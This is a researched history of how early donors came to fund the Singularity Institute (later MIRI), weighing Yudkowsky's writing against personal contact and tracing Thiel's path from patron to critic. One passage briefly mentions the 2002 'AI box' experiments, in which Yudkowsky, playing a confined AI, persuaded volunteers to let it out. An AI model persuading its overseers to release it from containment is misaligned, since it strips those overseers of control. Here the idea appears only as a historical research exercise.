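# Donors who came to fund AI risk work through Eliezer Yudkowsky's online writing

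## The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's writing and the need for donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, the danger that AI systems more capable than people escape human control and do catastrophic harm. In 2013 it took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its early years it relied on donations from individuals, some of whom had found it through the essays Yudkowsky published free online.

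The first donations for AI risk work were small and a handful of donors supplied much of the money, so the histories of fairly few people would show whether it came from Yudkowsky's readers. If most of it did, his essays and blog posts raised the money that started a research field, but if it came through friends, conferences and business contacts, the writing may only have given people who already knew him something to read.

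Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, never attended college. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview in Scientific American, attributes "the arrogance of the autodidact" to his writings and also calls him a stubbornly original theorist. At twenty, without a degree or a laboratory, he was unlikely to get an ordinary research grant, and he planned from the start to seek private money.

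### A charity founded to speed AI up

Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, at first wanted AI to come sooner. At seventeen, he announced his essay "Staring Into the Singularity" in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts called the Extropians. He gave the essay's motto as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

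Yudkowsky (2000) followed with a full programme, *The Plan to Singularity*, on 1 January 2000. It proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. The target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He saw AI as the remedy and wanted a superhuman mind to exist before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

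The institute's official papers seem more cautious. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose on tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with benevolent goals. In April 2001 the institute gained tax-exempt status and began to take donations. Its notice, which the nanotechnology organisation Foresight Institute carried on its news site, listed Friendly AI among the subjects of study and gave the long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI. Safety was thus a design feature of a machine that the institute itself meant to build soon.

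Safety has an even smaller role in Yudkowsky's later account. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that until 2000 his whole aim had been to get a superintelligence of any kind, by whatever method might work. In 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case he had been wrong to expect a superior mind to find the right morality by itself. He still intended to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

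He dated the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a September 2008 post, he wrote that he had looked back at his 1997 proposals and seen that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been lethal. He decided that he had to stop and admit he did not know how to do the job. This was an awkward admission for someone seeking donors. He wrote that people trying to build general AI give some credit to someone who says he is ready to write code if somebody will pay, but very little to someone who says he is not ready.

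The institute cancelled its programming-language project, Flare, in 2003. That April, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. The institute was slower to change the wording of its tax forms. From 2007 it referred in them to "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI, and from 2010 also to humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In 2013 it put research and advice first and included building a superhuman machine only "as necessary".

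Whether a reader's donation funded AI risk work depends on when they gave it. Someone who read the early essays and donated in 2001, once the institute was taking donations, was backing an effort to build AI quickly, with some thought for the AI's goals. A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky could fund work on AI risk in today's sense only from about 2003.

### What there was to read, and when

Yudkowsky himself came to the subject through a book. In a September 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vernor Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading a sentence about the point where history passes beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. "Staring Into the Singularity" appeared a few months later.

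In the 1990s his audience was a few mailing lists of transhumanists, people who hope technology will carry humans past their present limits. He wrote for the Extropians, published a technical essay called "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998, and started a list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999. *SITE* (2000), his announcement of *The Plan to Singularity*, gives the plan's length as 403 kilobytes, about that of a short book. The SL4 list opened in February 2000, named for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he used for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. "Creating Friendly AI" followed in 2001, and later essays on probability and explanation had less to do with machines.

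Yudkowsky's blog posts reached a different audience. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog on reasoning and its failures, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there until 2009. His several hundred linked posts on reasoning, minds and AI became known as the Sequences. He finished them in April 2009, two months after starting LessWrong, a community blog where readers could also post. In February 2010 he began a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which taught the same habits of thought to people who may never have heard of the Singularity.

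A subscriber to SL4 could write to Yudkowsky and get a reply the same day, so people on the mailing lists often got to know him as they read him. A blog reader could follow him for two years without his knowing it. It is therefore easier to tell whether donors who arrived after 2006 read his work before they knew him.

The argument these readers met began with the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find more, and they would quickly far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, took this idea as the institute's starting point.

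Self-improvement does not by itself make a machine care about people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the benevolence of an artificial mind as a separate question from how to create one, and expected its psychology to differ from ours in ways that depend partly on its designers. He was more pessimistic in the 2008 post, where he argued that only a small fraction of possible designs would turn out well, and that not knowing which ones gives us no reason to expect to pick one. Somebody therefore has to work out how to give a machine acceptable goals before anybody builds one that can improve itself, which is also the argument for giving money early.

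In November and December 2008, Hanson disputed the argument with Yudkowsky at length on Overcoming Bias. He mainly doubted that one project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world so fast. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### How little money it took

Yudkowsky was thinking about donors before the Singularity Institute existed. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he expected private foundation grants to be perhaps the best hope for funding at the start, and Silicon Valley millionaires to be the main source in the long run. He did not count on small gifts, because even charities that ask for them typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large donors. He thought the best outcome would be a single donor rich enough that nobody had to worry about funding.

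Yudkowsky named two ways to reach such people, publicity and private conversation. He ruled out cold approaches for the time being, because the people he most needed had learned to turn strangers away. He expected them to start helping after they read an article and became interested enough to get in touch. Yudkowsky planned from the beginning for this reading pathway, in which a person reads, comes to agree, then makes contact and gives. He guessed that it took at least a thousand actual readers to find one person who would help in the early stages, or perhaps a tenth as many among people already used to such ideas.

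The plan also gave rough costs for the institute's growth. Between $100,000 and $1 million would support one or two projects with at least two full-time developers. Whole development teams would need about $10 million, and the final push would need $100 million or more.

Eleven years later the institute was still at the lowest of those levels. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff and published his notes. According to the notes, the institute's total costs were around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Those four salaries come to about $226,000, a little under half of the total. Visiting fellows received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. The fellows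 programme cost about $15,000 a month.

Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. These are rough figures from a conversation, but Willey later gave exact gross receipts for 2009 of $631,794. A single gift of $100,000 paid for more than two months of the institute's work, so one person's decision to give or to stop could significantly change its finances for the year. A loss of that size could also hurt it, and in November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen a reported $118,803.

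The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using extra funding, although a real project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

Karnofsky's case shows that agreeing with the argument did not necessarily lead to donating. He told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including the danger from an unfriendly AI, and that he had seen few conclusive rebuttals to their arguments. But he would not endorse the institute, because he saw little sign that it had the right team and wanted achievements that outsiders would find impressive, such as patents or commercially useful inventions. Some of its supporters had argued to him that even a minute chance of success justified a gift when the stakes were so large. He rejected that reasoning, and the staff said they did too.

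### Four tests for a donor's history

A donor may have read Yudkowsky but given money for other reasons. Four tests help to distinguish such donors from those who gave because of his writing.

- Did the donor read him before meeting him or anyone else from the institute? A person who heard the argument first from a friend or at a conference, and then looked up the essays, came by another road.
- Does the donor say that the reading changed their mind? Plenty of transhumanists already expected superhuman AI, and for them the essays may have confirmed a belief or supplied an address for the cheque.
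- Did a gift follow, and how soon? Karnofsky's case is a warning here. A gift that came years later, after many meetings, also says less about the reading than one that came within months.
- Was another route open that would have been enough? This is the hardest to answer, since it asks what would have happened otherwise. A rich technologist in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the institute moved in 2005, might well have met its staff without ever opening a blog.

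These routes also overlapped. The staff told Karnofsky that the fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations, which suggests that living alongside the researchers for some weeks was an effective way to turn sympathisers into donors. Yet many of those fellows had first come across the institute on LessWrong, so it is hard to say how much of the money to credit to what they read there.

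Most of the evidence for the first two tests is donors' own recollections, often from years after the event, and these are weak evidence. Even accounts of Yudkowsky's own history disagree, though he had better records than any donor. His 2008 post dates his final change of mind to late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a LessWrong reference page by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates it to 2003. That small difference is enough to reverse the order of a donor's first essay and first meeting. Accounts of earlier events can also include later knowledge. In a current copy of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, the Yudkowsky of 2001 talks about "MIRI", a name the institute took twelve years later.

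Accounts of why someone donated also depend on the teller's purpose. When the staff described Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and by then a donor, to Karnofsky in 2011, they said that he had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. They did not mention that he had read anything. They wanted to impress a sceptic, and Tallinn's questioning of experts was more useful for that than his enjoyment of some blog posts. Someone asking donors about the influence of LessWrong would probably hear more about the posts. There is also a bias in who gets asked, because people who read the same essays and didn't donate have seldom had to explain why.

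Dated records are better where they exist. The mailing-list archives preserve Yudkowsky's 1996 announcement and the time he sent it, to the second, and a donor's first message to such a list can show that they were reading by then. Fundraising notices and tax filings can date the gift. None of these records can show when a reader became convinced, and usually the only evidence for that is the donor's own account.

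## Brian and Sabine Atkins: the founding donors of 2000

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and his wife Sabine founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky and were its first donors. Their money funded an attempt to build a superhuman AI. Until late 2002 they paid Yudkowsky a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. They knew him from the Extropians mailing list, so his online writing was already attracting donors six years before he started to blog.

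### Readers on a mailing list

Sabine Atkins (2000), in *Introducing another Atkins*, told the Extropians mailing list on 14 September that she had been subscribed since the end of 1998 and had met Brian there. She was 30, came from Fürth in Bavaria, and had moved to the United States that July. Apart from a few posts under her maiden name, Stoeckel, she had been "just a lurker". Yudkowsky was posting to the list then, so she very probably read him for months before she had any dealings with him. She read the other posters too, and it may have been Brian who first interested her in Yudkowsky's ideas.

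Brian Atkins was exchanging messages with Yudkowsky by the middle of 1999. On 23 June, in *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Atkins (1999) replied to a post in which Yudkowsky imagined volunteers on the internet building an AI as capable as a person. In that scenario, the AI learns to improve its own code, and within a day it has mastered nanotechnology and is rebuilding the planet. Atkins, who was 25, thought it might be nice to get into space before that happened. Failing that, he would send a copy of his mind, running on a computer, to watch from a distance and try to chat with whatever emerged.

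Yudkowsky (1999) replied under the same title 33 minutes later. He thought copying a human mind was much harder than writing an artificial one from scratch, and he told Atkins, who had raised the danger half in jest, that even the next galaxy would not be a safe distance. He found this prospect "rather heartening". The absence of visible aliens suggested to him that superhuman minds elsewhere had gathered up even those of their makers who fled, and he thought they were more likely to have done so out of kindness than malice.

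The two had evidently come across each other before, because Yudkowsky recalled an earlier remark by Atkins about the internet. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, they met on the list after both had taken part in it for several years. When replies came within the hour, reading someone's posts was almost the same as getting to know him, so we can't tell from the June messages whether Brian followed Yudkowsky's posts for long before first writing to him.

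Brian had at least heard of the longer essays, since the post he answered mentioned "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky's reply referred to Elisson, the essay's main character, and explained the reference in a note at the end, so he did not assume that everyone on the list had read it. By September 2000 Sabine had apparently also heard Yudkowsky speak in person, since she remembered seeing another list member at his session on *The Plan to Singularity*. This may have been at the Foresight Institute's gathering in May, for which Yudkowsky had rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI".

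### From the list to an institute

Yudkowsky had been hoping to meet somebody like Brian. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), the charter of his Singularitarian list, repeated a complaint about the Extropians that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything. He wanted the new list to attract "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers. Membership was by approval, but he thought the movement had plenty of clever people and too little money, so he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. The list opened on 11 April 1999, though its charter mistakenly says March. His exchange with Brian two months later took place on the older Extropians list, despite its supposed shortage of people with money.

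That September, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how their institute and the Foresight Institute had begun, including where the early funders came from. He warned them not to take the question as a promise. *The Plan to Singularity* included a chapter on a future "Singularity Institute", so anyone on the list could read that he wanted an institute, and how he meant to pay for it, for almost seven months before it was founded.

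The three founded the institute in Atlanta in July. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July, while the 2005 article has 22 July. On 2 August, in *Research Fellowship rules?*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked the Extropians what paperwork a fellowship required, who would withhold his tax and whether he could deduct health insurance. Several people had advised the institute not to take on employees. A fellowship also suited the work, because he would be working alone until the institute was ready for a coding project with several programmers.

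### What the money paid for

The Atkinses' support was modest, but it covered the institute's only researcher. In 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that he would need about $32,000 a year to be as well off without their support, which puts the value of the free housing at roughly $8,000 a year. If they paid at the same rate from August 2000 to October 2002, the cash came to about $54,000, and the cash and housing together to about $72,000. These totals are estimates, because *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post analyzing the institute's tax returns, has no figures for 2000 or 2001, and the couple may have made other gifts. They probably supplied most of the institute's money in its first eight months, before it began to take donations in April 2001.

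The fellowship mostly produced writing. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* and "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001, and a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", his most detailed theory of how to build a mind, in April 2002. In May 2001 the futurist website KurzweilAI.net published a short introduction to Friendly AI, which drew more attention to the institute. In 2002 he also ran his first two "AI box" experiments. In each, he played a confined AI and persuaded a volunteer to let it out. The Atkinses, who had found Yudkowsky on a mailing list, were paying for writing that would introduce later supporters to him.

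The donors knew that they were paying for an attempt to build superintelligence. In September 2000 Brian Atkins, writing as a director of the institute, quoted a message in which Yudkowsky said, "We're here to build the superintelligence." In *Re: Rambling Rant*, from January 2002, Atkins called the cause "just another way to reduce a reducible risk", with the bonus that it did so for the whole planet and not only himself. He added that accelerating the Singularity was now simpler than signing up with Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, and pointed readers to the donations page. The comparison suggests that the risk he had in mind was death from any cause, and that he expected a faster Singularity to reduce it.

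According to the 2005 article, the founders talked at length beforehand about the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence. By 2005 the institute had come to stress the danger much more, so the messages of 2000 and 2002 are better evidence of what the Atkinses thought they were funding.

### How far reading explains the gifts

The timing strongly supports the case that the Atkinses came to fund AI risk work through Yudkowsky's online writing. Brian's first dated exchange with Yudkowsky came thirteen months before the founding, and the fellowship was in preparation within days of it. Sabine almost certainly read Yudkowsky's writing before she contacted him. It is uncertain whether Brian did the same, although he too seems to have known Yudkowsky in writing before he knew him any other way.

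It is much less clear that the reading changed their minds. Both had joined a list for people who expected technology to transform humanity, and Sabine also belonged to the Extropy Institute, the German transhumanist group DE:Trans and the Cryonics Institute, another organisation that freezes the dead. In her introduction, she does not mention being persuaded of anything. Yudkowsky's writing may have convinced the couple of two narrower claims, that a small, determined group could build a self-improving AI within a few decades and that he was the person to fund. According to the 2005 article, he and Brian both accepted the first claim, but it is unclear from the article who held it first.

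The gift would probably not have happened without the list. Yudkowsky had no university or employer through which a businessman might have met him, and Sabine lived in Germany until the month of the founding. She and Brian would probably not have met each other either. The Foresight Institute's gatherings were another way to meet Yudkowsky, but the session Sabine remembered was about a plan he had already posted online. Much of the credit belongs to the conversation on the list. Someone who had only read his essays on a web page might have sent a cheque, but would probably have wanted to know him better before giving him a place to live.

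### The appeal of November 2002

The arrangement ended on 7 November 2002, when Yudkowsky (2002) relayed Brian's announcement in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. After "a long series of personal financial issues", Brian and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially. They would stay on the board, and Brian stressed that they still thought the institute was well worth helping.

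Yudkowsky told the list that he was in no immediate danger, since he had savings and an earlier major donor, whom he did not name, had paid for four more months of the fellowship, from November to February. After that he would need about $32,000 a year to keep his position as it was. He could survive on $24,000, but would probably have to give up conferences. If nobody came forward, he would spend his savings and then look for a job that left him some mental energy for the work. He would count that as a failure, because he did not think the work could realistically be done part-time.

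Brian noted that donations were still coming into the institute's main fund, but Yudkowsky could not be paid from them. He was a director as well as a fellow, and the institute had chosen, though the law did not require it, to pay him only from gifts that donors had expressly released for the fellowship. Its main researcher was therefore short of a salary even though, according to the 2011 analysis, the institute took in more than it spent in 2002 and 2003.

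He had little hope of large foundations. He wrote that most of them defined their interests too tightly for a "maverick" project, that their funding cycles would delay any money by many months, and that their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to each other. His one example of a good prospect was the Ashoka Foundation, and he had asked someone to consider nominating him to it. He preferred small foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities), where one or two founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone. But he thought individuals were the most likely source of money, and he asked readers to suggest people who were both reachable and interested, but not Bill Gates.

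Yudkowsky had been more hopeful about foundations in *The Plan to Singularity*. But his description of the work had changed less than his later account of a break in late 2002 suggests. This appeal still listed building a Singularity movement among the institute's first steps, along with working out as much Friendly AI theory as possible in advance.

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, sent a reply that shows what a sympathetic reader might want to see before donating. Finney (2002) advised Yudkowsky to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his goals, and set new ones for the next 12 to 24 months. He also urged Yudkowsky to get a degree, because credentials often counted for more than good ideas. Karnofsky asked the institute for similar signs of achievement in 2011.

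Yudkowsky refused the degree. In *The nature of academia*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that a doctorate had done nothing for the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler, whose critics went on mocking him without doing the mathematics. Yudkowsky thought sceptics of AI would likewise raise a new objection as soon as he answered the old one. He wrote that people read "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" and "either you get it or you don't". He was relying on the text to convince people without help from his own standing. That may have been enough on a list of transhumanists who already knew him, but it gave a potential donor who didn't know him little basis for deciding whether to fund him.

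### Who paid next

The unnamed donor's money would have run out at the end of February 2003. The institute's tax returns record grants to Yudkowsky in 2003 and 2004, so someone had taken over the funding. The forms describe his work as "of unique relevance and value" to the Singularity, AI or Friendly AI, according to *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the LessWrong analysis. They also state that no public funds went into the grants, which fits the rule about earmarked gifts, but they do not name the donors.

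Emerson (2004) thanked the institute's donors for March and April 2004 by name in *The SIAI Voice*, its first bulletin. Edwin Evans had given $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200, two people had given $200 each, and five others were sending between $10 and $150 a month. With two months of the regular gifts included, the total is a little under $9,200, about nine-tenths of it from Evans and Rauhala. These gifts were for the institute as a whole, so they did not necessarily pay Yudkowsky.

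Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, planned a separate matching challenge to fund his salary. Major donors would match gifts up to $10,000, and all the money would go towards what the bulletin called a "subsistence salary". Jason Joachim, already a monthly donor, made the first pledge, of $2,000. The challenge ran from July to October 2004 and raised $35,000, slightly more than the yearly sum Yudkowsky had asked for two years earlier.

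Emerson posted the bulletin to SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, so the appeal went to people who already read him or talked with him. The bulletin does not record how Evans, Rauhala or Joachim had found the institute. The institute did not rely on the lists alone to keep its donors. According to the 2005 article, its move to Silicon Valley that year brought it close to dozens of donors and supporters.

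## Peter Thiel and the large donors of 2005 to 2008

The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. On 20 December that year, Peter Thiel began matching other people's gifts to it, up to a total of $100,000. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, and he ran a hedge fund, Clarium Capital. He apparently met Yudkowsky at a dinner, unlike the Atkinses, who had known Yudkowsky through writing for at least a year before they paid him anything.

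### The dinner and what came before it

*Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015) gives the most specific account of the meeting. Its reporter had talked to Yudkowsky and to Michael Vassar, the institute's former president. According to the article, Yudkowsky and Thiel met at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005, and Yudkowsky asked Thiel to speak at the first Singularity Summit the following May. The article does not mention Thiel reading anything. It appeared about ten years after the dinner and is not fully reliable on the institute's early days, since it traces the first backers to Foresight, while the messages of 1999 and 2000 trace the Atkinses to the Extropians list.

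An account from the time gives more credit to Yudkowsky's ideas. In April 2006, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, praised Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, for a run of successes that ended with winning Thiel as "advisor and patron". Emerson wrote in to correct the impression that he alone was responsible. He said Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's vision and objectives, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work". That could mean essays Thiel had read, or research Yudkowsky had described to him in person. Emerson was also being generous to a colleague, so his remark is weak evidence that reading came first.

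Thiel's own recollections are vaguer. A blogger for The New Atlantis summarised him as saying, on a panel at the 2009 Summit, that once he found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board. The summary leaves out how he found out. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he dated his involvement in "all these things" to twenty years earlier and described the mood of "circa 2003". That is two years before the dinner, but he was speaking loosely about an interest in new technology. *The Optimist*, a book about Sam Altman and OpenAI excerpted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, dates his first funding of the institute to 2005.

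Thiel could not have read Overcoming Bias before he met Yudkowsky, because the blog opened in November 2006, nine months after the matching challenge closed. If he read anything by Yudkowsky before they met, it would have been the older technical essays, such as "Creating Friendly AI", but there is no mention in these accounts of him reading them.

Thiel's comments on the Singularity suggest that he did not get the idea mainly from Yudkowsky. Ronald Bailey interviewed him at the second Summit, in September 2007, for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, and asked whether the great break in history would come from greater-than-human intelligence, as the institute argued. Thiel said there were "a whole slew of versions", involving computers, enhanced humans, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that it was very hard to know which would dominate. He also declined to say how likely any of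 it was. Yudkowsky made a much narrower case in his essays, about a machine that rewrites itself.

In the same interview Thiel named Solzhenitsyn and Tolkien as authors who had shaped his politics. When Bailey asked why he supported the institute, he called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem" and named no author or essay. He said he generally looked for work that would benefit everybody but only after 20 to 40 years, which was too long for a company, and that such work was often too unconventional for governments and universities. Research on radical life extension also met this standard, and it got more of his money. In 2006 he pledged a matching grant of $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds anti-ageing research, 35 times what he had offered the Singularity Institute the previous winter.

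Thiel therefore seems to have become a donor through personal contact. There is no good evidence that he read Yudkowsky first or that reading changed his mind. He gave within a year of the dinner, soon enough that the meeting could explain the donation. He could also have found the institute without Yudkowsky's writing, since he lived among the people who went to Foresight's dinners and the institute had just moved to the area.

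The writing may still have helped indirectly. Yudkowsky had no degree or company, so he was probably invited to such dinners partly because of his essays.

### What Thiel gave

The first challenge was by far the institute's largest fundraiser to that point. Its 2004 appeal had raised $35,000. The challenge raised $200,000, including Thiel's half, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article. The institute planned to spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and the Summit. Thiel also joined its board of advisers.

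A second challenge, for $400,000, followed in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described it as "backed by" Thiel, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* said he had funded it. But the institute thanked its "matching fund donors", in the plural, in its announcement, and Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* credits Thiel with half of the $400,000.

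Thiel's recorded gift for 2007 was smaller than that, at $125,000. The $400,000 may have included both the matching money and the gifts it matched, as the $200,000 figure for the first challenge did. In that case the large donors needed to give only $200,000. Thiel and another donor, Brian Cartmell, together gave exactly that much in 2007, though this may be a coincidence.

His later gifts were larger, and included the $250,000 that the institute's staff reported to Karnofsky in 2011. Thiel also held an event, "Breakthrough Philanthropy", where he offered to match his guests' donations to eight unusual organisations, including the Singularity Institute and Foresight, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. A reporter quoted in Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* guessed that 200 people came, so the Singularity Institute could have received at most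 about $200,000 in matching funds.

The Thiel Foundation gave $1,627,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026. Jaan Tallinn, the best-known donor who came through Yudkowsky's writing, has now passed Thiel by $4,447, but Thiel had given more for the institute's first two decades. The comparison is rough, because the totals for recent donors include matching funds that their gifts attracted. It also leaves out $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the grant programme through which Tallinn distributes much of his money.

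### The Summit as a meeting place

At the Singularity Summit, the institute could meet wealthy people who had never read Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Thiel as the summit's founders. But when Emerson wrote to Fight Aging! in 2006, he insisted that it was a Stanford event, which the university's Symbolic Systems Program had organised and the institute had only co-sponsored, along with a student transhumanist group.

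The arrangement let a charity with very few staff use Stanford's name. The press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed Yudkowsky on a programme with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Thiel and another investor, Steve Jurvetson of the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, also spoke.

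The following year the institute wanted to attract a large audience to its Singularity Summit. It charged $50 for tickets that would normally cost hundreds of dollars because it wanted to raise awareness, as Emerson (2007) explained to the SL4 mailing list in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Thiel hosted a more exclusive party at his San Francisco townhouse to launch the event. Bailey, who first met him there, counted perhaps 100 guests from the technology world.

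This probably helped the institute beyond Thiel's own donations. Fight Aging! had already remarked on the "cachet" his support would bring among people with money, who thought he had an excellent sense of what to invest in. Thiel later advised Tallinn on how to recruit other rich donors. A guest who donated after such a party might have read the essays, but only after hearing Thiel's endorsement.

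In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up that was trying to build advanced AI, according to a New York Times profile reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, so the institute's connection with its largest donor also helped to finance the kind of AI project the institute was warning about. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

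The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, at the end of 2012. According to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the conference eventually paid for some research.

### Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell

Two other people made large gifts in 2007. Robert Zahra gave $123,000, almost as much as Thiel, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. The three gifts together came to $323,000.

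Neither Zahra nor Cartmell seems to have said publicly how he found the institute. Cartmell's total on MIRI's list is $146,700, and his 2007 gift was about half of that. Zahra is not on the list, although his gift was nearly 25 times the minimum for inclusion. MIRI names only donors who wish to be recognised, so he may have preferred privacy.

The dates limit what either man could have read. Yudkowsky had been blogging for less than two months at the start of 2007 and about thirteen months at the end. The Sequences were unfinished, and LessWrong did not yet exist. A donor in 2007 could have followed the early posts on Overcoming Bias, known Yudkowsky from SL4 since 2000, or heard Thiel speak at Stanford.

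Zahra and Cartmell together gave 61 per cent of the $323,000. Most of this money, even with Thiel included, came through Yudkowsky's writing if both were readers, and none of it did if neither was. It would be a mistake to count them as readers or as non-readers, and especially to assume they were readers because many later donors were.

Thiel was already paying for the institute's expansion before Yudkowsky wrote the first post of the Sequences, so the posts cannot explain why he began. The gifts of 2007 arrived while Yudkowsky was writing the rest. Because these donors helped support the charity that employed him, some of the money that came through dinners and conferences probably helped produce the posts that persuaded later donors, much as the Atkinses had paid for the essays of 2001 and 2002.

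### From patron to opponent

Thiel's support probably ended around the middle of the 2010s. He still had ties to the institute's circle in 2012, when he put $500,000 into MetaMed, a personalised-medicine company that Vassar left the institute to start with Tallinn. In 2013 he spoke at the first effective altruism summit. The LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) mentions that appearance and describes him as inactive in the community for about a decade. MIRI now lists his foundation among its past contributors, meaning it gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026.

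Thiel gave his own explanation in the Oxford Union talk of January 2023. He remembered the Singularity Institute as a group that wanted to speed technology up while being "a little bit careful". By 2015 he had reconnected with people there and felt that they were no longer pushing AI as fast. He said the group had "devolved" into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone from transhumanist to Luddite. He then read aloud from an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims. Thiel said the post had finally confirmed his suspicion. He did not say outright that this was why he stopped giving, but it is the most likely reason.

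His memory of the early institute was partly right. Yudkowsky had lost confidence in a quick route to safe AI by about 2003, but the institute had not updated its website to reflect this by the time Thiel became a donor. In the comments under the Fight Aging! post of April 2006, a critic quoted a page on which the institute still promised "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Someone answering for the institute admitted that parts of the site were four or five years out of date, and said the staff were not confident that an intelligence explosion would turn out well. Thiel could have found support for either view, depending on whether he read the site or talked to the staff.

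Thiel clearly favoured acceleration. In the 2007 interview he said the best course was to "just hit the accelerator really hard", because otherwise less free countries or terrorists might develop the technology first. Yet he did not dismiss the danger. He told Bailey that he wanted the path of technology to be "positive rather than negative", and the institute's 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, quoted him as wanting a forum for serious research into making AI "friendly to humans". He seems to have regarded friendliness as a problem to solve on the way to advanced AI. He funded work on AI risk but never accepted that the risk was a reason to slow down.

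When Bailey asked him about the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous, Thiel replied that only a "totalitarian world-state" could enforce such a ban. In 2025 he made a similar argument in religious terms. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises him as warning that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and arguing that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. New Statesman (2025) quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

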